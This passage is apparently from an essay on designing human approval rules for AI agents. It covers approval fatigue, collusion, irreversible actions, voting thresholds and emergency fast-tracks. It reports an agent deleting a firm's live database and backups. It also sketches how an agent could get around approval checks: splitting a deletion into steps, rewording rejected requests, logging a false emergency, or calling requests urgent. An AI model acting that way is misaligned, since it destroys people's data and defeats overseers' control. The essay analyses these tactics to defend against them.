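These games leave out much of what makes two officials safer than one. The players earned about €14 each, faced no investigation and could not report a partner who suggested taking the money. In a real firm, an approver who proposes a corrupt deal to a colleague risks her job, and that risk may deter her even if the colleague would have agreed. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a veto protects against bribery only if somebody is willing to use it, and that people who deal with each other repeatedly may talk each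 other out of using it. Scartascini and colleagues' model, described earlier, relied on the same kind of repeated dealing to produce good policy, but repeated dealing can equally support cooperation against outsiders.

A firm therefore faces a tradeoff in letting approvers talk. Discussion helps honest approvers share their doubts, but it can also help dishonest ones coordinate. One compromise is to have each approver record a first answer and a reason before any discussion, and to let someone outside the group see when an approver changes a no to a yes. Stating who would suffer may also help. Leib, who worked on a review of experiments in which people could lie together for gain, writes that dishonesty spreads within groups but that groups are more honest when they believe their lies hurt others.

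### Approving agents all day

People tire of constant requests from AI agents, and this "approval fatigue" can lead them to approve without reading. Wang and colleagues compare it with security warnings in web browsers, which they say people click through more than 90% of the time.

An overall approval rate, such as the 97% among Claude Code users, doesn't show how common this is. If 1% of requests are harmful, a user who refuses only those and a user who approves everything will have approval rates one percentage point apart. To find out whether approvers are paying attention, a firm has to look at how they respond to harmful requests.

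Familiarity makes the problem worse over time. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards based on observation and interviews, a nurse asks why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that has not changed in three shifts, when "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She is usually correct. If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, an approver who sees 100 a day meets a harmful one about every ten working days and gets no reward for being careful in between.

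Software often makes it easy to stop reviewing requests. Many agents offer an "always allow" button, and Wang and colleagues warn that each click widens what the agent may do, while nothing in these systems narrows it again. An experienced user may therefore see fewer requests than a new one because she has already granted most permissions. A firm's 1-of-1 rule can gradually become no rule without anyone deciding to drop it.

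Requiring more approvals can add to the overload. Suppose three people share 300 requests in an eight-hour day. If each request needs one approval, each person reviews 100 and has 4.8 minutes per request. If each request needs all three, each person reviews 300 and has 1.6 minutes per request. For comparison, nurses in Sydney took 6.4 minutes to check one dose. Three rushed approvers could then provide less protection than one careful approver. If the careful approver lets through 20% of bad actions and the rushed approvers make independent mistakes, the three do worse once each lets through more than about 58%. The break-even point is lower if they tend to overlook the same things.

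*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, identifies one way groups of agents can fail: oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. Agents can multiply their requests in minutes, and a firm cannot train new approvers that quickly.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy for overload is a cap on how many requests each approver handles in a day. Once she reaches it, further requests wait or go to someone else, and the agents have to slow down. The evidence for caps is indirect. In Sydney, nurses were more likely to do the required second checks at weekends, perhaps because the wards were less busy, but those checks were mostly primed, so it is unclear whether patients benefited. MASAI better supports the idea behind a cap, which is to direct human attention to the cases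 most likely to need it. Wang and colleagues found no agent product that adjusted its approval requests to risk as of April 2026, although the automated check that Anthropic made its default that August does something similar.

A cap also forces a firm to choose which actions get several approvers. If the imaginary firm's three approvers can each review 40 requests a day properly, the firm has 120 reviews a day. It could review 120 refunds once each or 40 refunds three times each. It could also approve small refunds automatically and keep nearly all 120 reviews for releases and deletions.

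Because approval rates reveal so little, a firm can plant harmful requests that it has written itself among the real ones and count how many each approver refuses. The software must block these requests even when everybody approves them. Hospitals run comparable exercises. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff worked through a simulated room with planted hazards and found or avoided a median of six out of eight. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, and the median participant performed one of the seven steps of a proper double-check, weaknesses that would not have shown up in a log of completed doses.

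A small test gives only a rough estimate. If an approver refuses 16 of 20 planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Pooling several approvers' results helps, and giving them all the same test also shows how often they fail together. If two approvers each miss 20% of the planted requests and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss the same 4%. If they both miss the same 12% instead, the second approver adds much less than independence would imply. Most firms lack past decisions with known answers, as the previous section noted, and these tests could supply them. But the tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to plant, and an approver who learns to recognise the fakes will score well without getting better at catching real dangers.

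Review time is easier to measure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for describing what a financial firm's agents may do, defines a level of autonomy at which a person approves every important action. Under the draft, a firm cannot truthfully claim that level if its logs show "reflexive acceptance". Someone who approves a 900-word request in five seconds has not read it. A long review is much weaker evidence that someone has, because the approver may have left the window open while doing something else. The Sydney nurses spent several minutes on each check, but compulsory checks did not detectably reduce errors.

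Those nurses mostly lacked a separate view of the facts. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original prescription and see her colleague's check only after finishing her own. If a firm has one approver check the request for a deletion and another check the archive, as the previous section suggested, the one checking the archive should therefore start with only a list of the files. Skitka's students show why making the archive available, or even telling people to consult it, is not enough. An approver who can't see the agent's summary until she has answered has to look in the archive herself. The 2026 trial supports this arrangement for experienced nurses, although checking each set of medicines took about five minutes longer.

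Even if the first approver relies on the request, it can give her better information than a summary. Hsu and colleagues would show her the specific resource the action will affect. For example, "Delete 4,112 files in the 1987 survey folder" gives her more to question than "clean up redundant data".

### Routine checks and rare decisions

Approval fatigue comes mainly from frequent, routine requests. Someone who gets three deletion requests a year will probably read each one, so the browser warnings and the nurse's remark about Wednesday are poor guides to how she will behave. The evidence on refunds and file edits, where requests arrive all day, doesn't show that a 3-of-3 rule for rare deletions is just a formality.

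Priming and reliance on a shared summary are more likely to carry over, because neither depends on boredom. High stakes do not prevent them either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes staged emergencies in which a child needs drugs immediately. Nurses had the chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. The teams worked under severe time pressure, so their results are more relevant to cutting off a network during an attack than to deleting records, where approvers can take a week.

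When decisions are rare, approvers also lack practice. In the 2026 trial, only the nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from a second checker. A manager who approves one deletion a year may be an expert on the archive but inexperienced at spotting misleading requests. A few rehearsals with planted requests would give her some practice, and would add little to her workload because she has so few real requests to review.

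Bribery matters most for rare decisions, since a routine $40 refund is too small to justify bribing three people. But the laboratory games kept the same partners together for many rounds, which let trust grow between them. Approvers who meet for only one decision have less opportunity to build that trust. A firm could therefore choose approvers for its most dangerous actions at random from a qualified pool, and not tell them who the others are until each has answered. It would lose some of the benefit of discussion and might not get the person who knows the archive best.

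For routine work, the optional checks in Sydney suggest an arrangement that takes less work than a compulsory second approver. One person approves each refund or minor change and may call in a colleague whenever she is unsure. When she is confident, this adds almost no work. It will not catch a mistake she is unaware of, so it suits actions whose worst outcome the firm can tolerate.

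## Why should an irreversible action need more approvers?

An irreversible action should usually require more approvers because the effects of a wrong approval are permanent, while a wrong refusal may only delay the action. This argument holds if the firm learns something useful while it waits and if refusing does no permanent harm. The firm also has to know which of its agents' actions it can undo, and an undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible.

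### The value of waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old records, which would save the firm $12,000 in storage over the next year. There is a 10% chance that a court will ask for them, and if they have been deleted, that would cost the firm $100,000. Deleting them now is worth $2,000 on average ($12,000 minus 10% of $100,000), so it looks worthwhile.

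But the court will announce next month which records it wants. If the firm waits, it pays $1,000 for another month of storage and then deletes the records only if the court does not want them. Waiting is worth $9,900 on average (90% of $11,000). The option value of keeping the records for a month is the difference, $7,900.

Waiting is worth this much only because the firm learns something from the court and cannot recover deleted records. If the court had nothing to announce, waiting would just give up a month's savings. If the firm could restore the records at no cost, it should delete them today and restore them if the court asked, which would be worth $10,900.

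Being able to wait raises the best threshold because it makes wrong refusals cheaper. A wrong approval costs the firm $88,000 either way. If the firm could delete the records only this month, a wrong refusal would cost $12,000, so a wrong approval would cost about 7 times as much. If it can decide again next month, a wrong refusal costs only $1,000, so a wrong approval costs 88 times as much.

The three approvers from the section on errors independently approve 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. If two of them approve the deletion and one refuses, the odds that it is harmless are about 23 to 1, compared with about 820 to 1 if all three approve. The best rule is therefore 2-of-3 if the firm must decide now and 3-of-3 if it can wait.

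### Voters whose interests change

Those three approvers all want the same thing. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) gives a different reason for a high threshold when people's interests differ and change over time.

In their model, a group votes on a project that would run for two periods. In each period, the project costs everyone the same amount and benefits each person with probability one half, independently of the other people and of the other period. Before the first vote, each person knows only whether she would benefit in the first period. If the project passes, nobody can stop it. If it fails, each person learns whether she would benefit in the second period, and the group votes again. The group has to choose one threshold before it knows how costly its projects will be.

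Suppose five department heads vote on moving the firm's customer files to a new system for two years. The system would be worth $100,000 a year to each department that benefits, and every department would pay the same yearly cost, which could be anywhere from zero to $100,000.

If there is only one vote, a head who benefits this year expects $150,000 in benefits over the two years, so she votes yes if the yearly cost is at most $75,000. A head who does not benefit this year expects $50,000 and votes yes if the yearly cost is at most $25,000. They disagree only when the yearly cost is between $25,000 and $75,000. Over that range, the first head gains $50,000 on average and the second loses $50,000. Because the gains and losses are equal, a simple majority is the best rule.

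The possibility of a second vote changes how people vote in the first. If the yearly cost is $76,000, a head who benefits this year expects to lose $2,000 by starting the project now. Under a 3-of-5 rule, she expects to lose $3,625 by waiting, because the others may well start it next year, when she may not benefit. She therefore votes yes despite the expected loss. Under 4-of-5, the project is less likely to pass against her wishes, so she expects to gain $1,375 by waiting and votes no.

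The opposite mistake occurs with cheap projects. If the yearly cost is $15,000, a head who does not benefit this year would gain $20,000 on average by starting now. Under a 3-of-5 rule she votes no, because the project will probably pass next year anyway and waiting is worth about $27,000 to her. Under a 4-of-5 rule, waiting is worth about $13,000, so she votes yes.

A higher threshold reduces both mistakes, though it also blocks some good projects. When every cost is equally likely, Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two-thirds of the group, which rounds up to 4-of-5 for five people. By their formula, each department head gains an average of about $22,400 under 4-of-5, $21,600 under 3-of-5 and $19,800 under 5-of-5. They state that a simple majority is the worst of these rules, worse even than unanimity, but their formula supports this only for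 groups of nine or more.

Being able to wait can also leave the group worse off. With a single vote and a 3-of-5 rule, each head would gain about $23,400 on average, more than under any of the three rules with a second vote. One person deciding alone can't lose from having the option to wait, since she can ignore it, but a member of a group also has to consider how the others will use it.

The loss disappears if the group can use a lower threshold for the first vote than for the second. A firm could try this by requiring more approvals whenever an agent resubmits a rejected request. However, Messner and Polborn doubt that most groups could tell a new proposal from an old one presented as new. Agents would make this harder because they can reword a request in seconds, and a check like EP-QUORUM's hash treats a request with any changed detail as a new action.

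### Projects that the group can partly reverse

Messner and Polborn also let the group end the project in the second period. Ending it is free with some probability and otherwise too expensive to be worthwhile. Ending it takes as many votes as starting it.

The best threshold stays between 7/11 and three-quarters as reversal becomes easier, though one might expect it to fall. In an example with 51 voters, it rises from 34 votes to 36 or 37. When a large majority must agree to any change, the group's first decision will probably last for both periods. People then judge the project over its whole life and approve it mainly when it is cheap for everyone.

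In this model, a high threshold helps because people's interests change and the group can vote again, not because decisions are irreversible. The result also depends on a rule that reversing a decision takes as many votes as making it, and a firm does not have to adopt that rule.

### Approving because others soon will

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, study a group that votes each period on the same irreversible step until it accepts. In each period, every member learns whether taking the step would help or hurt her in that period.

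Let p be the share of people who would gain this period, and let δ be the weight people give to the next period relative to this one. If the group could reverse the step, it should take it whenever p is above one half. Since it cannot, it should take the step only when p is at least ½ + Δ, where Δ is the option value of declining:

Δ = δ × the average of max(0, Δ + ½ − p).

If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the best threshold is 59% when people value the next period half as much as this one, 69% when they value it 80% as much, and 76% when they value it 90% as much. The threshold rises because the more people care about the future, the more the group loses by giving up later choices.

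Too low a threshold can also lead people to rush into an irreversible step because they expect others to vote for it. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, 43% of people gain from the step in an average period, and people value the next period 90% as much as this one. It is then best never to take the step, and even those who would gain today agree. But if each person expects the others to vote for the step whenever it suits them, declining today only delays it a little, so she might as well vote for it when she benefits. If everyone reasons this way, they all vote as the others expected.

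In this example, the rush can happen under any threshold up to about 78%. A similar rush could happen at the imaginary firm if an agent asks every month to delete the same archive. An approver who would rather keep the archive may approve the deletion in a month when her department needs the storage money, because she expects her colleagues to approve it soon anyway.

Setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. One unit is the difference between gaining and losing from the step in one period. If the rush happens under a simple majority, the example's voters lose an average of 0.37 units each compared with never taking the step. If they value the next period 99% as much as this one, they lose 6.8 units, and the loss grows without limit as that weight approaches 100%. When the step is usually popular, each person loses less than one unit from too high a threshold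 as the weight approaches 100%. The delay is limited because people who expect the step to pass eventually, and to be good for them on average, start voting for it even in periods when it hurts them.

Moldovanu and Rosar also propose a two-sided rule, under which a large enough majority can settle the question permanently in either direction. With a margin of 70%, for example, the firm would delete the archive if seven of ten approvers said yes and protect it for good if seven said no. Any closer result would lead to another vote. In the example above, this prevents the rush if people value the next period more than about 92% as much as this one, whatever the margin. Declining today may now lead to a permanent no, so people have less reason to assume that the step will happen anyway. The rule only works if the firm can commit to keeping the archive.

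### Do these results apply to approvers?

The 64%, 67% and 76% figures apply to people who would gain or lose personally and whose interests change. In both models, a simple majority is best if the same people gain in every period. Moldovanu and Rosar's result also requires strong disagreement. A simple majority is also best in a variation where only 20% of people are at the extremes and most of the others are close to indifferent.

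Department heads voting on a new system may fit these conditions. Three approvers who are only checking whether a deletion is safe do not, because none of them gains from it at the others' expense. In that case, a firm should use the earlier comparison of odds and consequences, which supports a higher threshold only if waiting does little harm and provides useful information.

A delay helps approvers decide only if someone uses it to learn more. If three approvers leave a request untouched for a week, they will know no more about the archive than before. The firm should therefore give someone a question to answer during the delay, such as whether a court or a historian wants the records. If nobody can answer it, waiting adds no option value, though a wrong approval is still worse when it can't be undone.

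Approvers who see the same evidence may also differ in how long they are willing to wait. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, show that under majority rule a single very impatient member can rush the group. She will settle for either option on little evidence, so members who favour a different option from hers hurry to choose it before the evidence shifts towards her choice. A supermajority rule prevents this because one impatient member no longer decides the outcome. It tends to make the group deliberate too long, though in their example nearly everyone prefers that to deciding too fast. Unanimity goes too far because one extremely patient member can keep the group waiting almost indefinitely.

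Learning more can prevent a worthwhile decision when approvers have opposed interests. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) describes two factions that must both approve a project that will benefit only one of them, and neither knows which. They can agree while both are unsure, but once they find out, the losing faction blocks the project for good. The factions often wait longer than is best for the group, so a deadline is often worthwhile, even though one faction may gain from the delay. Approvers with a common goal do not have this problem, because information that takes no time or effort to get can only improve their decision.

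### When refusing is irreversible

All these arguments assume that the group can change its mind after a refusal. That may be false when an agent asks to cut off part of the network during a suspected attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attack is real. If it is, the intruder will copy the customer files within an hour, at a cost of $1 million. Staying connected while someone investigates therefore costs $100,000 on average, while cutting off that part of the network for the hour costs $20,000 in lost service.

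Here, cutting the connection keeps the firm's options open, because the firm can reconnect later but cannot take back files once they are copied. Option value is therefore a reason to require fewer approvals for cutting the connection, and perhaps several for staying connected.

Sometimes neither acting nor failing to act can be undone. For example, an agent might propose warning customers that someone may have stolen their data. The firm cannot unsend a false alarm, but customers who get no warning may lose money they never recover. Reversibility favours neither option, so the firm has to compare the size and likelihood of the two harms.

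### What an undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup can meet the first two conditions, but not the third if the action sent a message that an outsider has already read.

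In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the same command deleted the backups attached to the database. Such backups protect against a faulty disk, but not against an agent with permission to delete both them and the database.

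Whether the deletion was reversible depended on how the agent made it. PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company, Railway, and customers who deleted data through Railway's website could recover it for 48 hours. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, which deleted data at once. A Railway employee had told another customer that month that deletions made this way were permanent, in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Abdelwahab reports on the company's blog, but PocketOS could not have counted on that. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions made through the programming interface.

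A recall period like this lets a firm act now and reverse the action later, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour period ends on Sunday evening, before most staff return. A recall period works well for a deleted live database, because customers complain within minutes, but much less well for old records that nobody will look for until next year.

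Restoring the earlier state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a later edit on behalf of a colleague. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A method that removed only the agent's changes preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when they were on the same line. An undo therefore becomes less useful as other people build on the result, even if the backup is perfect.

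### What an undo costs

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish actions that an agent can exactly undo from those it can only compensate for, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket. Once the agent has taken an action of the second kind, planning cannot avoid the fee or effort of putting it right. A firm can reduce that fee or effort only by changing the tools, such as by choosing a ticket supplier that allows free cancellation.

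An undo may also fail. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action strongly reversible if some plan leads back to the starting point whatever the action's outcome, and weakly reversible if the plan might lead back but isn't guaranteed to. A deletion is weakly reversible at best if the backup is untested.

The threshold depends on both how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The table uses the same three approvers and the earlier example of records that a court might want. In the last four rows, the firm keeps a cheap backup copy until the court has ruled.

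| What the firm can do | Cost of a wrong approval as a multiple of a wrong refusal | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decide only now, with no backup | 7 | 2-of-3 |
| Decide again next month, with no backup | 88 | 3-of-3 |
| Decide again, with a backup that is free to restore and never fails | No cost | No approval needed |
| Decide again, with a backup that costs $5,000 to restore | 4 | 2-of-3 |
| The same $5,000 backup, but it fails one time in ten | 12 | 2-of-3 |
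| The same $5,000 backup, but it fails one time in three | 32 | 3-of-3 |

A reliable backup can therefore replace an approver, and may be cheaper. But the firm has to test the backup by restoring something from it, because the approvers cannot otherwise tell a backup that fails one time in three from one that always works.

### Reversible steps, irreversible chains

A series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. Suppose the firm has two copies of its archive. Deleting either copy is reversible, because the firm can recreate it from the other. But if the software labels every deletion of a copy as reversible, an agent could ask to delete one copy on Monday and the other on Thursday, get a single approval each time, and destroy the archive. The firm needs software that checks whether another copy still exists at the moment of deletion and requires more approvers to delete the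 last one.

Reading a customer file changes nothing, and visiting a web page usually looks harmless, but an agent that does both may leak the file's contents to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats anything that could send data outside the firm as irreversible once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model. It would have required approval before all 29 harmful actions that they could link to an attack, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have caught 18. It would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The 11 additional actions were all caught by treating web visits as possible leaks, so the result may not extend to other chains of actions.

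Long chains of actions are also harder to undo, even when nothing in them is permanent. If an agent takes 50 steps and each undo works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of undoing all 50 is about 61%. Undoing also takes more work, because the agent may have to undo everything it built on an early step before correcting it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes software that, before the user confirms a rollback, lists which steps it can and cannot restore. An approver would find the same list more useful before the chain begins.

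Zhai and colleagues suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come last. An agent clearing out the archive could sort the files, copy the valuable ones and check the copies before it asks to delete anything. The approvers would then have one irreversible step to judge and could inspect the copies before deciding.

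## How many approvers can an urgent action wait for?

An urgent action can often wait for three approvers, or even nine, if the firm asks more people than it needs and acts on the first answers. When there is no time for that, the firm can approve certain actions in advance, or let the agent act at once and have people confirm the action later. But any fast route gives an agent a reason to call its requests urgent, so the agent should not decide which requests qualify.

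### How long the answers take

Suppose each approver answers a request after 20 minutes on average, independently of the others. Suppose also that answer times follow an exponential distribution, so that someone who has not answered yet is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, however long she has already taken. The average wait for k answers from a pool of n people is then

20 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)) minutes.

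Each term is the wait for one more answer, which gets longer as fewer people are left to answer. With a pool of three, three answers take 6.7, 10 and 20 minutes in turn, or about 37 minutes in total, and more than half of that is the wait for the last person. With a pool of six, three answers take only about 12 minutes, less than the 20 minutes one named approver would take alone.

A larger pool also makes very long waits rare. The third answer takes more than an hour about one time in seven with a pool of three, but only about once in 12,000 requests with a pool of six. The second figure is too optimistic if all six people live in the same city, because they all sleep at night, so the firm needs approvers who are away at different times.

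With these answer times, when the pool has only three people, all three sign within 15 minutes of the first signature (EP-QUORUM's default window) only 28% of the time. With a pool of six, three people sign within that window 85% of the time.

Some actions can't wait even that long. Huang and Zhou's telecoms centre has five minutes to handle each alert. In a pool of six approvers, at least one would answer within five minutes in 78% of cases, and in a pool of 12, at least three would do so in only about half. The firm could pay people to watch for requests. If three people each took two minutes on average to answer, all three answers would arrive in less than four minutes on average. Otherwise, the firm needs a method that doesn't make the agent wait.

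### Counting the first answers

A larger pool has a drawback that depends on how the rule treats refusals. The table uses the approvers from earlier sections, who independently approve 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones.

| Rule | Average time to approve a good action that passes | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 20 minutes | 90.0% | 20.0% |
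| Pool of three, all must approve | 37 minutes | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Pool of six, the first three to answer must all approve | 12 minutes | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Pool of six, three of the first four must approve | 14 minutes | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| Pool of six, any three approvals are enough | 15 minutes | 99.9% | 9.9% |

If any three approvals out of six are enough, a bad action can pass despite three refusals, and 9.9% of bad actions do. If the first three people to answer must all approve, the firm keeps the full protection of a 3-of-3 rule and gets its answer in a third of the time. Requiring three of the first four takes slightly longer and blocks far fewer good actions.

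A deadline is a less effective fix. Under the any-three rule, a bad action that passes takes 34 minutes on average, because approvers usually refuse it several times first. If every request lapsed after 20 minutes, only 3.0% of bad actions would pass, but the share of good actions that pass would fall to 78%. The three-of-the-first-four rule passes fewer bad actions and more good ones than this deadline would.

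To count first answers, the software has to record a refusal as an answer and close the request once enough people have replied. EP-QUORUM would need an extra check for this.

The first people to answer may be the least careful. Suppose three of the six approvers skim requests and answer in 10 minutes on average, while the other three read them properly and take 30. All of the first three answers then come from skimmers 25% of the time, compared with 5% if everyone were equally fast. The firm could instead pick three people at random and replace anyone who does not answer within a few minutes. That would take longer but interrupt fewer people. When all six receive every request, three may read it unnecessarily, so sending requests to all six suits a few urgent requests better than a steady stream.

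### Approving defined cases in advance

Approvers can also decide before the emergency. The imaginary firm's approvers might agree in March that an agent may cut off part of the network whenever a separate monitoring system detects files going to an unknown address. Because no attack is under way, the firm can give them a week to decide and require all three to agree. If the monitoring system detects such a transfer in July, the agent can act without waiting. The weakness is that the approvers have judged only a description of the case.

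*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes a similar division between defined cases for nuclear weapons. It describes a procedure in which a US president can order a first nuclear strike alone, and proposes requiring two more people to sign off. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name someone else to do it. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack, so it would add no delay when time is shortest.

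*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that proposals to require more approvers generally distinguish a first strike from a response to an attack. The proposals differ greatly in how many people they would involve. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* describes a bill that would require Congress to declare war before a first strike.

In Betts and Waxman's plan, each extra person answers one narrow question. A firm could copy this to save time, because a second approver who only has to confirm that an alert came from the monitoring system can answer much faster than one who has to judge the whole response.

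An exemption for attacks removes the extra check when a false report of an attack would do the most harm. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* warns that a false alarm could push a president into a hasty "retaliation". Likewise, an AI agent that can write to the monitoring system's log can record a false emergency and so exempt itself from the extra approval.

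Advance permission can also outlast the reasons for it. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders letters authorizing them in advance to use nuclear weapons. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice, but Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the letters. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces, believed he had inherited the authority of his predecessor, Curtis LeMay, to order an attack if he lost contact with the president. More recently, *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how thieves tricked two members of a financial platform's five-person council into signing advance approvals that never expired.

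An advance approval should therefore have an end date, name the agent that may use it, and limit what the agent may do. For example, the firm could let an agent cut off one part of the network for one hour, and require the approvers to renew the permission every three months.

### Acting first and confirming later

If an action is easy to undo, the agent can take it provisionally while people decide whether it should continue. The suspected attack from the previous section shows how much money this can save. There was a 10% chance of $1 million of damage within an hour, and cutting the connection for that hour would cost $20,000. Suppose the damage builds up steadily over the hour, and the approvers favour cutting the connection in 90% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms.

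| What the firm does | Average cost per alert |
|---|---|
| Never cuts the connection | $100,000 |
| Waits for one named approver | $42,000 |
| Asks six people and waits until two of the first three approve | $19,000 |
| Cuts the connection at once for the full hour, with no review | $20,000 |
| Cuts it at once, then lets two of the first three to answer decide whether to keep it cut | $8,500 |

The last method does the least harm because people still correct most false alarms, and the intruder gains nothing while the approvers deliberate. It depends on the cut-off being easy to reverse. An agent can't provisionally delete the only copy of valuable records, though it could hide them from users until the approvers decide. It could also put a suspicious payment on hold instead of cancelling it.

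A provisional action needs a time limit, or it may become permanent because nobody reviews it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) addresses this problem for governments after a terrorist attack. Under its plan, a president or prime minister could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A majority of legislators could then extend it for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the votes.

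Ackerman gives several reasons for the rising threshold. Few modern legislatures could sustain 80% majorities, so the emergency would probably end unless attacks continued. A leader who will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use the powers sparingly. And legislators who supported the first declaration can later vote to end the emergency without seeming indifferent to the danger.

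Ackerman prefers this to a fixed limit. Poland's constitution allows 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the state of emergency must end even if the crisis continues. He thinks officials in that situation are tempted to break the law.

The imaginary firm could let an agent cut off part of the network for 15 minutes without approval. One approver could extend this to an hour, two approvers could extend it to four hours, and three could extend it to a full day. This schedule also fits the time needed to gather approvers, since the firm can't gather three people in the first five minutes but can easily do so within four hours.

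The agent must not be able to reset the number of approvals it needs by briefly reconnecting the network and then cutting it off again. Under Ackerman's rule for this problem, the majority needed to declare a new emergency would fall only gradually after the last one ended, on the same timetable by which it rose. In the firm, an agent whose cut-off lapsed after four hours would need three approvals to impose another soon afterwards.

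A rising threshold also gives whoever wants the extension more reason to hide bad news. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties immediate access to all the government's documents and most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. Similarly, the firm's approvers should see the network logs as well as the agent's report on how well the cut-off is working.

Such rules have little track record. In South Africa's simpler version, a simple majority can approve the first few months of an emergency, and later extensions need 60%. When Ackerman wrote, one party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency without anyone else's vote. A firm whose approvers all report to the same manager would have the same weakness. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) and *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) also criticise Ackerman's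 plan.

### More approvers in exchange for no delay

An organisation can also let people skip a waiting period if enough of them agree. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, used to do this. Its token holders govern it by voting and elect a 12-member Security Council. According to Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), nine members could change the network's software immediately, while seven could change it after delays of three, seven and three days.

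The delays were meant to give others time to stop a bad change, but the same 12 people made both kinds of decision. If seven of them agreed on a harmful change, the other five could not stop it, because intervening required nine. The proposal concluded that the effective threshold was therefore 7-of-12. Users could still withdraw their money before a change took effect, but they had only about two days. The token holders voted to raise the lower threshold to nine.

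*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* now requires nine approvals for both ordinary and emergency actions. Ordinary actions still go through the waiting periods. Emergency actions take effect at once, but the council must publish a report afterwards. A vote of all token holders typically takes at least 27 days, or 42 for changes to the software or the constitution.

Nine approvals can arrive quickly enough for an emergency if the pool is large. If each member answered in 20 minutes on average, getting nine answers from a pool of 12 would take about 25 minutes, less time than getting all three from a pool of three. The difficulty is finding 12 competent people who will answer at any hour. ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum, acknowledges in its guidance that a higher threshold makes coordination harder but malicious action less likely, and suggests requiring four approvals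 from the eight members of its own council.

In April 2026 Arbitrum's council used its emergency power to freeze about $71 million from a $292 million theft the weekend before from a project called Kelp DAO, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed a core part of the software so that it could move the money without the holder's consent. It left the token holders to decide later whether to release the money.

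The freeze was fast, but releasing the money was slow. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* reports that the token holders supported releasing the money to help the victims. By then, people with old court judgments against North Korea had obtained a 1 May order restricting the transfer. Arbitrum DAO's *26 May, 2026* (2026) lists a vote on an amended release, with voting due to close on 28 May, more than five weeks after the freeze. A provisional action can therefore last much longer than anyone intended, even when most people agree on how it should end.

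### Who decides that an action is urgent?

Arbitrum's constitution reserves emergency powers for a "true security emergency", such as a serious flaw in a network that the token holders govern. A theft from a separate project does not clearly qualify. Several people who replied to the council's announcement supported the freeze but asked who decides when the power applies and what would prevent its misuse. In practice, the nine or more members who wanted to act also decided that it was an emergency.

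Ackerman doubts that a better definition would solve this. He argues that in a panic, a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch the wording. A definition becomes useful when the president has to keep asking other people for their votes, because doubters can then point out where the facts don't meet it. AI agents make definitions easier to stretch, since an agent can write a plausible argument that almost any request qualifies.

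The Roman Republic separated the decision to declare an emergency from the power that came with it. One of the two consuls, the chief officials, appointed a dictator for up to six months but could not appoint himself. Declaring an emergency therefore reduced a consul's power, which gave him a reason not to declare one. By Ackerman's account, Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years and none stayed beyond the limit. An AI agent that asks for urgent treatment has the opposite incentive, because that treatment makes its task easier.

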